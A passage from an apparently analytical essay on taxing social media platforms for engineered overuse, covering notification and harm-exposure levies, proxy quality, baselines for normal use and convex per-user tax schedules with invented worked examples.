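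However, the platform would choose which minutes to cut based on profit, not harm. Suppose a heavy user spends an hour watching short videos that earn 3 cents a minute and an hour on friends' posts that earn 1 cent a minute. A tax of 2 cents a minute would make only the friends' posts unprofitable, so the platform would cut those back. In the PISA data, life satisfaction fell more steeply with hours of social media than with hours of communication, so this could be the wrong hour to cut. Belgroun and colleagues raise a similar problem with a good course on YouTube, which takes as many minutes as a run of entertaining clips. They would look for ways to distinguish kinds of screen time, though they don't want to rank education above entertainment.

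The law would have to count each person's minutes separately. Belgroun and colleagues describe a proposal to regulate very large platforms based on measures such as average daily use or the daily use of the most active 20% of users. Average use would make a poor tax base, because a platform could lower it by signing up more occasional users. If 100 people average two hours a day and another 100 join for ten minutes a day, the average falls to 65 minutes, even though the first 100 still average two hours.

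### Notifications and shares

Belgroun and colleagues suggest adding a charge on notifications to the charge on time. For each user, with n notifications and a threshold of n̄, the extra charge would be:

charge = 0 if n is below n̄

charge = f(n − n̄) if n is at or above n̄

The proposal doesn't specify the function f or the threshold. As an invented example, suppose a user's first 10 notifications each day are tax-free and the platform pays a tenth of a cent for each one after that. The platform would then pay 3 cents a day for a user who receives 40 notifications daily.

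An advantage of taxing notifications is that the platform decides how many to send. Belgroun and colleagues would tax them because frequent interruptions fragment attention and lead to mistakes. The platform can lower its bill by sending fewer, which reduces interruptions. It could also combine five notifications into one, which probably helps too, or move its prompts to email, which may not help. The tax would have little effect on someone who opens the app unprompted and stays for three hours.

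Shares are harder to tax well because users decide whether to share. Germano and co-authors have modelled a tax on likes and shares. A platform could respond to such a tax by hiding the share button, asking people to confirm before they share, or giving predicted shares less weight in the ranking score. These changes would slow false rumours, but also useful warnings and family photographs. On X, the tax would cover sending a post to a friend, which seems healthier than scrolling alone.

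Because a weighted ranking score lets one kind of engagement make up for another, a tax on shares may also push the recommender towards viewing time. If the platform earns as much advertising revenue from a minute of viewing without sharing, the tax gives it a reason to replace widely shared posts with ones that people view for longer but share less. Taxing several kinds of engagement, as Belgroun and colleagues propose for time and notifications, makes this substitution less profitable.

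They also suggest that a tax rising with the number of advertisements shown could have an unwanted effect. Platforms might show more advertisements to the people who click most often, because each taxed advertisement is worth more when shown to them.

### Exposure to harmful content

The philosopher Mihaela Popa-Wyatt proposes charging for harm more directly. Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *Why the under-16 social media ban needs a price tag*, sets out a Digital Harm Levy based on the Harmful Content Exposure Rate (HCER):

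HCER = impressions of harmful content / all impressions

An impression is one showing of an item to a user. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, would define the categories of harm, and independent auditors would calculate the rate from anonymised platform data. The levy would be progressive, so platforms with a higher HCER would pay more, but Popa-Wyatt gives no tax rates. The government would first settle the audit standards, then run a 12-month pilot in which platforms report their HCER without paying, and finally enforce the levy in full through the existing British digital services tax.

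According to Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, a platform could pay less without deleting anything, by demoting harmful posts, slowing the spread of posts that draw a strong early response, or redesigning the recommender. The paper cites YouTube's Violative View Rate, an estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, as evidence that platforms can make a similar estimate for the levy. This makes the sampling look feasible, but YouTube is counting content it has already chosen to prohibit. The levy would also cover lawful content, where there is more room for disagreement about what to count.

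Because HCER is a proportion, a platform can lower it without reducing harmful exposure. Suppose a user sees 200 posts a day, 4 of them harmful, for an HCER of 2%. If the platform adds another 200 harmless posts, the HCER falls to 1%, but the user still sees 4 harmful posts and spends about twice as long scrolling. The platform would then owe a smaller levy after increasing engagement. If the levy were charged on the number of harmful impressions instead, adding harmless posts would not reduce it.

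Even a count of harmful impressions would miss much of the overuse described in the previous section, because someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching harmless cooking videos would add nothing to the count.

### The dispute over proxies

Popa-Wyatt's main objection to advertising taxes is that they tax revenue as a proxy for harm. A platform pays less if its advertising revenue falls, even if it promotes just as much harmful content, and pays the same if it promotes more harmful content while its revenue stays constant. The IRL Act's exemption for platforms without personalised feeds partly addresses this problem, but Romer's schedule and Acemoglu and Johnson's flat tax include no comparable provision.

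The usual objection to taxing harm is that someone has to define it. A tax authority can measure revenue or minutes without reading any posts, but it can't calculate HCER until a regulator has defined harmful speech. *‘Polluter Pays’* (Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh) points to categories that British law and Ofcom already help to identify, such as intimate images shared without consent, dangerous challenges and instructions for violence. These are fairly clear, but outrage, contempt and hostility towards other groups, which Popa-Wyatt also says engagement-driven systems amplify, are much harder to define. Popa-Wyatt (2023) had already said that regulators would have trouble balancing free speech against limits on harmful content.

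Popa-Wyatt replies that the levy would throttle speech rather than censor it, because people could still post whatever the law allows. That is a real difference, but the recommender could still hide a lawful post from nearly everyone. The levy would also encourage platforms to be overcautious. If a classifier cannot reliably distinguish a post promoting an eating disorder from one about recovering from it, the platform saves tax by demoting both. A government that disliked a movement could also press the regulator to widen the taxed categories.

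One economic argument for restricting speech is that a single speaker can offend millions of people and would lose little by staying silent. *Polluting Words* considers this argument and concludes that the case for legal restrictions on offensive speech fails. The paper is about restrictions rather than taxes, and offence differs from serious harms such as incitement to violence. But a levy on exposure depends on a similar judgment about which speech harms others. Solferino's *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* models hate speech as an epidemic and derives an optimal tax on its amplification. The model treats the prevalence of hate speech as a variable, like the number of people infected with a disease, but a real regulator would first have to decide which posts count as hate speech.

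Some proposals avoid judging content by taxing something less directly tied to the harm. For example, ICTworks, a site about technology and development, considers taxing the databases behind recommender systems if measuring online polarisation proves too complex or controversial. The rate could rise with the amount of data, so that Facebook would pay more for each additional unit than a small app. The site also raises the main objection, that platforms use data for good purposes as well as bad. A platform that deleted data to reduce its tax might recommend fewer divisive posts, but it might also get worse at finding what people enjoy.

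Belgroun and colleagues defend proxies by comparing them to carbon taxes, which many countries levy even though economists still dispute how much damage carbon does. The comparison only partly works. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, so the dispute is about the tax rate, not what to tax. Minutes of engagement differ in how much harm they do, so a tax on minutes could have the right average rate and still charge the wrong amount for most of them.

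Popa-Wyatt's objection is therefore strongest against taxes on advertising revenue. It is weaker against a tax on minutes above a threshold, at least for overuse, because the excess minutes are a large part of the harm. For violent or abusive content, a tax based on HCER or a count of harmful impressions targets the harm more directly, but it requires a regulator to make judgments about speech.

### How much a proxy loses

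Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, measure how good a proxy is by regressing harm on the tax base, which means finding the straight line that best predicts harm from the base. The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the ideal tax's welfare gain that a tax on the proxy can achieve.

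The reason is that the loss from a wrong tax rate grows with the square of the error. Suppose the tax on some kind of minute is 1 cent too high. It discourages minutes that were worth up to 1 cent more than their full cost, for an average loss of half a cent each. If the tax is 2 cents too high, the average loss per discouraged minute doubles, and so does the number of minutes discouraged, so the total loss is four times as large. A regression line minimises the sum of squared errors, so it also gives the best available tax rates:

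R² = 1 − (squared errors of the best tax on the proxy) / (squared errors of a flat tax at the average harm)

This formula compares a proxy with a flat tax, so a proxy with an R² of zero does no better than charging the same amount for every minute.

In this invented example, an app has four equally common kinds of minutes: friends' posts and short videos, each during and after a user's first hour of the day. Friends' posts earn 1 cent of advertising a minute and short videos earn 3 cents. Neither does any harm during the first hour, but after that friends' posts do 1 cent of harm a minute and videos do 3 cents. The table compares a flat tax, the best tax on advertising revenue (50% here), and the best tax that depends only on whether the user has passed one hour. All amounts are in cents per minute.

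| Kind of minute | Harm | Flat tax | 50% advertising tax | Tax after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' posts, first hour | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Videos, first hour | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Friends' posts, later | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Videos, later | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sum of squared errors | – | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The advertising tax has an R² of 1 − 5/6, or 17%, and the threshold tax on later minutes has an R² of 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The threshold tax therefore achieves two-thirds of what the authority could gain by replacing a flat tax with the ideal one. With no tax at all, the squared errors would add up to 10. Compared with no tax, the flat tax achieves 40% of the possible gain, the advertising tax 50% and the threshold tax 80%.

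Jacobsen and colleagues applied the test to American cars. A car's lifetime carbon emissions depend on how much fuel it burns per mile and how many miles it travels before it is scrapped, but fuel-economy standards cover only the first. Across car models, the regression has an R² of 0.29, and they conclude that the standards recover a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also accounts for how long cars last. Random measurement error reduced the gain much less. Regulation based on an older, noisier test of fuel economy still achieved more than 95% of the possible gain.

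If the same holds for platforms, small random errors in counting minutes would matter little, while leaving out a major cause of harm would matter a lot. HCER resembles a fuel-economy rating because it measures the share of posts that are harmful but not how many posts people see. A tax on minutes depends on how long people watch, regardless of what they watch.

Nobody seems to have measured harm per minute well enough to run this regression for social media. The model also assumes a competitive market with one market failure, in which each product does a fixed amount of harm per unit, but the harm that Bursztyn and colleagues describe depends on how many other people use the platform. The simple formula also requires that close substitutes do not tend to have similar tax errors. In the example, the tax on later minutes is 1 cent too high for friends' posts and 1 cent too low for videos.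 If the platform can easily swap one for the other within a session, the tax does nothing to discourage the swap, and the loss is larger than the R² implies.

The example also makes the advertising tax look better than it is, because it assumes that a cent of tax discourages the same number of minutes whichever tax base the law uses. If a free service has almost no cost for each minute it provides, a tax that takes half its advertising revenue may not discourage any minutes.

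The model's most serious limitation for an engagement tax is that it takes products as given, whereas the tax is meant to make companies change them. A tax base that follows harm closely may stop doing so once it is taxed. Suppose the platform in the example responds by moving its most compelling videos into the untaxed first hour, so that each minute of video in that hour does 2 cents of harm instead of none. If the other figures stay the same, the R² of the tax on later minutes falls from 67% to 20%.

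## Finding a baseline for normal use

The worked example in the previous section treated all use after a user's first hour as potential overuse, without giving a reason for choosing an hour. A real law needs a baseline, an estimate of how much a person would use a service without engineered overuse. Lawmakers could set the tax threshold at the baseline or elsewhere, such as well above it to spare people who are content with heavy use.

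Nobody can observe a baseline directly, because it describes how someone would use a product that doesn't exist. The main candidates are the user's past use, use under a simpler feed, the amount users say they want, health guidance and an industry average. Experiments and surveys provide evidence on most of these, but we can only reason about how well each would work in a tax.

### Past use

Past use is the easiest baseline to calculate. Platforms already log each account's minutes, so a law could tax any increase over the user's average for an earlier period, such as the previous year. This assumes that the earlier use was healthy. If someone has spent four hours a day on an app for years, their baseline is four hours and the platform owes nothing for that use. This method also can't set a baseline for new users, because they have no past use to average.

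Use also tends to grow. The Washington Post and a group of researchers followed 800 American TikTok users for five months. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. UW News (2024) describes a similar rise among 347 people who gave their TikTok data to researchers, from an average of about 29 minutes on their first day to 50 minutes on day 120.

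A baseline fixed at the light users' original 32 minutes would make 39 of their 71 minutes taxable. If the authority reset the baseline after the first month, only 17 would be taxable. A baseline that updated every month would leave most of the increase untaxed. The heavy users would generate almost no tax under any of these rules.

Not all of the growth is overuse, though. As Allcott and colleagues point out, a habit can reflect learning that benefits the user, such as finding out which accounts are worth following. A fixed baseline would tax that growth too. It would also be wrong for anyone whose circumstances change, such as a student who barely opens Instagram during exams and uses it normally all summer. And a platform that knew the tax was coming could inflate its users' baselines first.

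### Use under a different feed

Another approach is to estimate how much people would use a service if its recommender weren't trying to hold their attention. Platforms can measure this by keeping a small random group of users, called a holdout, on a simpler feed and comparing their use with everyone else's.

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Guess and co-authors worked with Meta in 2020 to move some Facebook and Instagram users to roughly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, the time these users spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). That review, which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, also gives results from Facebook's and Twitter's internal tests.

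In a newer and larger experiment, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without the company's help, paying nearly 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed.

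| Platform | Alternative feed | Period | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Semi-chronological | 10 days | Time down 3% and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Semi-chronological | 3 months | Time down 20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Semi-chronological | 3 months | Time down 10% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Chronological | Years | About 38% fewer posts shown per day |
| Indian video platform | Random | 1 month | Time down 35% |
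| X, 2023 | Chronological | 7 weeks | Engagement down 0.06 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

Smaller studies of short video had results similar to most of these. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on a less personalised feed. They opened the app less often, used it for less time and reported better self-regulation, but enjoyed it less. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalisation for four weeks, and those users kept using the app less afterwards.

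The results vary too much to give a single baseline. With the 2020 figures, a user who spends 100 minutes a day would have a baseline of 80 minutes on Facebook and 90 on Instagram. These figures are also group averages. Nobody can see how long a particular person would have spent on the other feed that day, so the authority would have to apply the average reduction to everyone, which would be wrong for many people. In Kalra's experiment, the average user viewed 14% fewer posts, but users who had previously seen the most toxic content viewed 23% fewer.

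### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, even though it seems to leave the choice of posts to the user, because users chose which accounts to follow partly on the recommender's suggestions. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. This may help to explain why switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations while switching it off made little difference. Felton's distinction between joining social media and quitting it also applies here. A heavy user who moves to a chronological feed today may still use the service more than they would if they had never seen the personalised one.

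Chronological order also changes what people see in ways that have little to do with overuse. It favours accounts that post often, and it removes some of the platform's protections. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that Meta's usual ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' "chronological" test groups usually keep some quality filters, so the label covers several different products. A chronological feed can also keep autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling.

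The drop in use therefore includes some minutes that people wanted to spend on the feed. Some people leave sooner because they feel less compelled to stay, and others because the feed is worse at finding posts they like. The lower enjoyment among the 88 TikTok users suggests that the second effect is real. Kalra's random feed is an even less plausible baseline for normal use, since no platform would choose to offer it.

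Lawmakers could also base the baseline on a feed that isn't chronological. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several algorithms that re-rank feeds to reduce polarisation. Overall, they reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. If lawmakers used one of these as the standard on X, the baseline could be higher than actual use, in which case the platform would owe nothing.

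European users of large platforms can already opt out of personalised recommendations. In *Recommender systems need the tobacco treatment* (2026), a forum user describes doing this on YouTube and still watching favourite channels, but more intentionally. People who look for that setting probably differ from those who don't, so their use may be a poor baseline for everyone else, although measuring it requires no experiment.

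### A holdout is not the whole platform

Even a perfect holdout changes the feed for only a few people, which is the limitation Felton identifies in trials of quitting. A tax is meant to change the feed for everyone, which could have a different effect.

Kalra's treatment reached only 1% of the platform's users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. If every feed were random or chronological, creators would stop designing videos to rank well and might post more often instead. Friends' behavior matters too. If a user's friends also cut back, the user would have fewer of their posts to see. Allcott and colleagues leave such effects out of their model, but expect them to magnify overuse across the population if one person's use encourages another's.

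The two groups in an experiment can also influence each other through the recommender's training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a test in which one group's algorithm favours recent posts. That group's behaviour trains the shared model to rank recent posts higher, so the control group also sees more of them, and the measured difference between the groups is misleading. The problem is sometimes small. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the researchers expected little interference because they treated only 10% of users and changed about 0.25% of those users' daily recommendations. Replacing the whole feed for everyone would be a far larger change.

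Competing apps complicate the estimate further. The most affected users in Kalra's experiment reported spending more time on other platforms. If every platform had to change its feed at once, those users would have fewer compelling alternatives. Time on the original platform might then fall by less than it did in the experiment, and total time on social media might fall by more.

Changing the feed for a whole country and comparing it with similar countries would capture more of these effects. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* describes platforms doing this to limit network effects. The trial would need to run for a long time. When Facebook removed some quality rules from one group's ranking, most measures of activity rose in the first month but were lower after two years. If the baseline came from a ten-day test, both the direction and the size of the estimated effect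 could be wrong.

### What users say they want

The most direct method is to ask people. Allcott and colleagues asked participants whether they had used their smartphones too much, too little or about the right amount over the previous three weeks. Those who said too much or too little then gave the percentage by which they would ideally have changed their use. About 42% wanted no change, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than 20%.

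Asking people for a percentage is sensible, because they misjudge how many minutes they spend. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) found that participants underestimated their use of social apps by about 9% and overestimated their use of entertainment apps by about 11%. Suppose someone spends 150 minutes a day on social media, believes it is 136 and wants to cut back by a third. If asked for a target in minutes, they would say about 91, but a third off the logged figure gives 100. The authority would need a survey to get the percentage, and the platform's logs or a screen-time app to get the actual minutes.

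Stated wishes may track harm better than total minutes. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) examined which social media sessions people regretted. The gap between intended and actual use predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of length fell by half. This is good evidence that people regret a long session less when they planned it than when they didn't.

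But wishes are not stable. A survey covers a typical few weeks, while *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) points out that phone use varies between sessions and even within them. Answers also depend on the wording. In a French survey that Belgroun and colleagues cite, between a quarter and a third of users considered their screen time excessive, compared with more than half of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act* (Pałka and Ilczuk, 2026) reports that 36% of American adolescents say they spend too much time on social media, and that 57% of British girls and 37% of British boys agree with the statement "I think I'm addicted to social media". The populations differ, so the wording does not explain the whole range, but an authority could get very different baselines depending on the question it asked.

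This method would misclassify people who are so accustomed to heavy use that they no longer want less, and people who feel they ought to cut back but don't want to. Behaviour provides a partial check on the second group. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 78% of the participants with the time-limit tool set limits that constrained them and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Many people who said they wanted to cut back evidently meant it, though the guidance they received may have helped them do so.

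### Health guidance and industry averages

The authority could take the baseline from a health agency's guidance instead of estimating it, but few such numbers exist for social media. The World Health Organization's 2019 guidelines recommend no more than an hour of sedentary screen time a day for children aged two to four, who are much younger than most Instagram users. The American Academy of Pediatrics dropped its general two-hour limit for older children in 2016. Canada's movement guidelines cover older groups, recommending at most two hours of recreational screen time a day for children aged 5 to 17 and three hours for adults.

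The Canadian limits cover television and games as well as social media. Someone who watches two hours of television and scrolls for two hours is an hour over the adult limit, and the guidance doesn't specify which company should pay for that hour. A tax that applied the three-hour limit to each app separately would miss most overuse. Such guidance also sets the same limit for everyone of the same age. A housebound person who talks to friends online for four hours would count as an overuser, while someone who regrets most of a two-hour session would not.

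A different problem with an industry average is that it already includes overuse. Market research firms estimate averages from surveys, and Kalra cites a 2023 estimate of 151 minutes a day across all social media platforms. If the estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use applied to that figure, average use without them would be about 104 minutes. If every platform made its feed harder to put down, the average would rise, and so would the amount of untaxed use.

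An average can still inform people. In Brookings' *How to measure and regulate the attention costs of consumer technology*, Aileen Nielsen proposed that app stores display an app's "typical daily minutes of use", so that before downloading it, people could consider how much time they might spend on it. This figure would describe typical use without establishing how much use is healthy.

### One user under three baselines

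Suppose a user spends 150 minutes a day on one app and the platform pays 1 cent for each minute above that user's baseline. The user averaged 140 minutes last year. An experiment suggests that use would be 20% lower under a chronological feed, and the user would like to cut back by 40%. These figures are all illustrative.

| Method | Baseline | Taxable minutes at 150 | Taxable minutes if use falls to 130 |
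|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 140 | 10 | 0 |
| Chronological feed | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| Stated ideal | 90 | 60 | 40 |

The platform's daily bill for the same behaviour is 10, 30 or 60 cents, depending on the baseline. The incentive to change varies less. If the platform redesigns its feed and the user's time falls by 20 minutes, it saves 20 cents under either of the lower baselines but only 10 under the past-use baseline, because use below 140 minutes isn't taxed. With a single tax rate, then, the baseline mostly determines the size of the bill and the point below which reducing use saves no more tax. With rising rates, it also determines how much tax the platform saves for each minute cut.

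The table assumes that each baseline stays fixed when the user cuts back. If the authority instead recalculated the chronological baseline as 80% of current use, a drop to 130 minutes would lower the baseline to 104 and leave 26 minutes taxable, so the platform would save 4 cents rather than 20. A fifth of every user's time would always be taxable, which amounts to a flat tax of a fifth of a cent on every minute, with no allowance for ordinary use. To avoid this, the authority has to convert the percentage into a fixed number of minutes before it charges the tax.

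### One threshold or many

The baseline could be the same number of minutes for everyone. In 2019, Senator Josh Hawley's SMART Act proposed a limit rather than a tax, set by default at 30 minutes of social media a day for every user. A uniform baseline is simple, easy for platforms to predict, and unaffected by a user's history. But it wouldn't account for the large differences in overuse between people that Allcott and colleagues found.

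Personal thresholds could reflect those differences, but a threshold based on past use can mean the platform pays least for people who were already hooked before the tax began. If the threshold is instead how much time users say they want to spend, the platform pays nothing for someone who spends six hours a day and says that is fine, which may be right for some users but badly wrong for others. Each user's answer would also affect the company's tax bill, so the authority would need a way to settle disputes over millions of answers.

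As a compromise, lawmakers could set thresholds by age, with a lower one for teenagers, who are the focus of most of the concern. This would avoid judging each person separately. There is little evidence for particular numbers, however. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among participants under 30, but they did not study anyone under 18. Platforms would also need to know their users' ages. A 13-year-old who claims to be 20 would get the adult threshold, and stricter checks could require adults to show identification or submit to age estimation too.

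Privacy is a stronger reason to keep the rule simple. Someone who spends 45 minutes a day on each of four platforms has a total of three hours, but each platform records only its own 45 minutes. People also often split their use between a phone, a tablet and a work computer. To apply one personal threshold to the total, the authority or a contractor would need an identifier that linked all those accounts and devices. The database would show when people are awake, which services they use and perhaps who has admitted to losing control of their use. This information would be valuable to advertisers and could harm users if it leaked. It could also be wrong, for instance when a family shares a tablet.

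A uniform threshold for each platform needs much less data. The platform can add up the minutes on each account, calculate the tax itself and report only totals, such as how many user-days fell between 60 and 120 minutes. This misses people who spread their time across apps and undercounts the time of anyone with two accounts on the same platform, but those losses are probably worth accepting to avoid building a national record of screen time. Lawmakers could still use surveys and experiments to choose the threshold, perhaps with a separate one for minors, and revise it every few years.

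### Checking the minutes

The authority would still need to verify the platform's count. The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators some of the necessary powers over the largest platforms. Pałka and Ilczuk argue that these platforms' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks already cover harm to users' mental well-being. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission enforces it.

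Under Article 40 of the Act, the Commission and the national regulator where a platform is based can demand the data they need to monitor compliance, and can require the platform to explain how its recommender works. To study systemic risks, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can obtain internal data, which could include logs of time spent under different feeds. This access would help with estimating a baseline but not much with collecting a tax, because regulators may use the data they demand only to monitor compliance with the Act. A tax law would need its own power to inspect usage logs, along with a definition of a minute of use that covers cases such as a video playing in the background.

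Outsiders can also measure use without the platform's permission. The TikTok users in the University of Washington research downloaded and donated their own data, and Allcott and colleagues relied on their screen-time app. Volunteers rarely represent all users, so their data are a weak basis for a national baseline, but they are better suited to checking whether a platform reports use honestly. If several thousand volunteers let the authority compare their phones' records with the minutes the platform reported for the same accounts, a consistent shortfall in the platform's figures would be evidence of undercounting, even if the volunteers were unrepresentative.

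## Setting rates that rise with use

Once lawmakers have chosen a threshold, they have to decide how much a platform owes for the minutes above it. Carnovale and Ramirez (2022), in *Online Platforms & Mental Health*, argue that induced overuse is the heart of the problem and propose a charge on it. As Belgroun and colleagues reproduce the formula, a platform with n users in a country would owe:

T = t(x₁) + t(x₂) + … + t(xₙ)

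t(x) = 0 if x is below x̄

t(x) = f(x − x̄) if x is at or above x̄

Each x is the time one user spends on the platform, x̄ is the threshold, and f is a function that rises with the excess. The formula doesn't require f to be convex. If f were the square root of the excess, more use would always raise the platform's tax, but each further minute would add less than the one before, so the tax on an extra minute would be lowest for the heaviest users. f should also start from zero, so that the tax doesn't jump at the threshold.

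### A worked schedule

Suppose, with invented figures, that each minute of use earns the platform 1 cent of advertising, the threshold is 60 minutes a day, and the daily tax in cents is 0.01 times the square of the excess:

t(x) = 0.01(x − 60)²

marginal rate = 0.02(x − 60)

The table applies this schedule to three users and compares it with a flat 92.5% tax on advertising revenue, the rate that raises the same total. Amounts are in cents per day, except the marginal rate, which is in cents per minute.

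| | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 30 | 90 | 240 |
| Convex tax | 0 | 9 | 324 |
| Marginal rate of the convex tax | 0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Revenue left after the convex tax | 30 | 81 | −84 |
| Flat 92.5% revenue tax | 27.75 | 83.25 | 222 |
| Revenue left after the flat tax | 2.25 | 6.75 | 18 |

Under the convex tax, the first 50 minutes above the threshold are still profitable because the tax on each is less than the 1 cent it earns. The marginal rate reaches 1 cent at 110 minutes, where the platform's daily after-tax income from the user peaks at 85 cents. Every minute after that loses money, and beyond about 202 minutes the total tax exceeds the revenue from the user. Reducing the 240-minute user's time to 110 minutes would turn a daily loss of 84 cents into a gain of 85 cents.

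The platform would also gain 4 cents by getting the 90-minute user *up* to 110. The tax starts at the threshold, but the platform can still gain from more use beyond it. To narrow that range, lawmakers need a steeper curve. With a coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the platform would stop gaining at 70 minutes.

The marginal rate in this schedule starts at zero and rises smoothly. Because it doesn't jump at 60 minutes, the platform has little reason to bunch users there.

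The flat tax takes just as much money from the platform but leaves it 0.075 cents on every minute. The heaviest user is still the most profitable, and a longer session still earns more than a shorter one. If serving a minute cost the platform 0.1 cents, the flat tax would make every minute unprofitable, including the light user's.

### Basing the rate on revenue

Carnovale and Ramirez would make the tax proportional to the revenue that an additional unit of the average user's time brings in. Belgroun and colleagues explain that they chose revenue because it is difficult to put a monetary value on the harm that excessive use may do to mental health. In the worked schedule, this means multiplying the tax by the platform's revenue per minute, r:

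t(x) = 0.01r(x − 60)²

The marginal rate is now 0.02r(x − 60), which equals r at 110 minutes for any r. A platform that earns 3 cents a minute therefore stops gaining at the same point as one that earns 1 cent. Under the original schedule, the 3-cent platform would keep gaining until 210 minutes. A revenue-based tax fixes the amount of use at which platforms stop gaining and lets the rate schedule vary between companies, while a harm-based tax fixes the rate schedule and lets that amount of use vary.

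Setting the tax in proportion to revenue per minute is practical because the authority can estimate that revenue from a company's accounts and usage logs, without settling any dispute about mental health. The tax also keeps up with advertising prices. And a platform couldn't make its taxed minutes profitable again just by showing more advertisements in them, because the extra revenue would raise its tax in proportion.

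The disadvantage is that the tax doesn't depend on harm. One platform could do twice as much harm as another with the same revenue and usage, yet pay the same tax. If a recession halved advertising prices, the tax would halve too, even though a sleepless night would be just as harmful.

Basing the rates on the average user's revenue causes a further problem, because advertisers pay much more for some people's attention than for others'. Suppose the average is 1 cent a minute. The platform would stop gaining after 85 minutes from a user who earns it half a cent a minute, but not until 210 minutes from one who earns it 3 cents. Among heavy users, it would have the strongest reason to keep those whom advertisers value most. Separate rates for each user would fix this, but the authority would need to know what the platform earns from each person.

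The accounts may also overstate what the late minutes earn. If advertisers pay less for a tired user's last views of the day, a tax based on average revenue will make further use unprofitable for the platform before 110 minutes.

### Basing the rate on harm

*Applying a Pigouvian Tax on Social Media Platforms to Free Up Time* (2024), a student entry in the Global Essay Competition, proposes a similar tax on each user's time above a threshold, but sets it to cover the total harm of excessive use. Matching the total isn't enough, because a flat tax could raise the right sum while charging too much for the 61st minute and too little for the 240th.

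To find the right rate at each point, let R(x) be the platform's profit before tax from a user who spends x minutes a day. Let h(x) be the harm that this use does to the user and to everyone else, after subtracting what they gain from it. The best level of use for society maximises R(x) − h(x), and the platform maximises R(x) − t(x). At the best level of each, one more minute adds nothing, so the slopes are equal:

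best for society: R′(x) = h′(x)

best for the platform: R′(x) = t′(x)

The platform will therefore choose the best level for society if t′(x) = h′(x). In other words, the marginal tax rate at each level of use should equal the marginal harm at that level. (For minutes that people are glad to have spent, net harm is negative, and the rule strictly calls for a subsidy. A tax with a threshold charges nothing instead.)

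Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, point out that the authority needs less information to set this curve than to set the best flat rate. Under the worked schedule, the platform that earns 1 cent a minute stops at 110 minutes and the one that earns 3 cents stops at 210. If the schedule equals the harm, both stop at the right point, and the authority doesn't need to know what either platform earns.

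Now suppose the authority charges a flat 2 cents for each minute above 60. The first platform stops at 60, giving up 50 minutes that were worth more than the harm they did, and the second never stops. To choose the best flat rate, the authority would need to know the harm curve and how many platforms of each kind there are. Kaplow and Shavell use this argument against Weitzman's comparison of taxes with quantity limits, which assumes a flat rate.

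In the same example, a tax schedule based on revenue would stop the 3-cent platform at 110 minutes instead of 210. The 100 minutes in between would have earned 300 cents and done 200 cents of harm, so society loses a dollar a day for each such user. This counts advertising revenue as a benefit to society. Someone who thinks the advertisements mostly persuade people to waste money would calculate a smaller loss, or none.

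### Setting the rate under uncertainty

Nobody knows the harm curve for social media, so any tax rate, including zero, is a guess about harm. Kaplow and Shavell propose taxing expected harm. If the evidence suggests that a user's 130th minute is equally likely to do no harm or 2 cents of harm, the marginal rate for that minute should be 1 cent. That rate will be wrong in either case, but no other rate does better on average.

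Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes that the harm a firm causes is unrelated to the firm's cost of reducing it. They find this reasonable for pollution, since the way a chemical affects the body has little to do with the technology for filtering it out. The assumption is less reasonable for recommender systems, because the qualities that make a feed hard to put down may also make it lucrative. The platforms that lose most by cutting heavy use may therefore be the ones doing most harm. Kaplow and Shavell note that the best schedule changes somewhat in such cases, because a firm's choice reveals something about its harm. If a platform kept many users at 200 minutes despite a high tax, that would suggest its feed was unusually compelling, so the top rates should probably be higher than the average harm at 200 minutes implies.

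Allcott and colleagues' estimate of overuse gives a rough idea of how steep the curve might be. It implies a loss of 22 cents a day from an average of 48 excess minutes. The worked schedule charges 23 cents for the same excess. The close match is a coincidence, but it suggests that a coefficient of 0.01 is at least the right order of magnitude.

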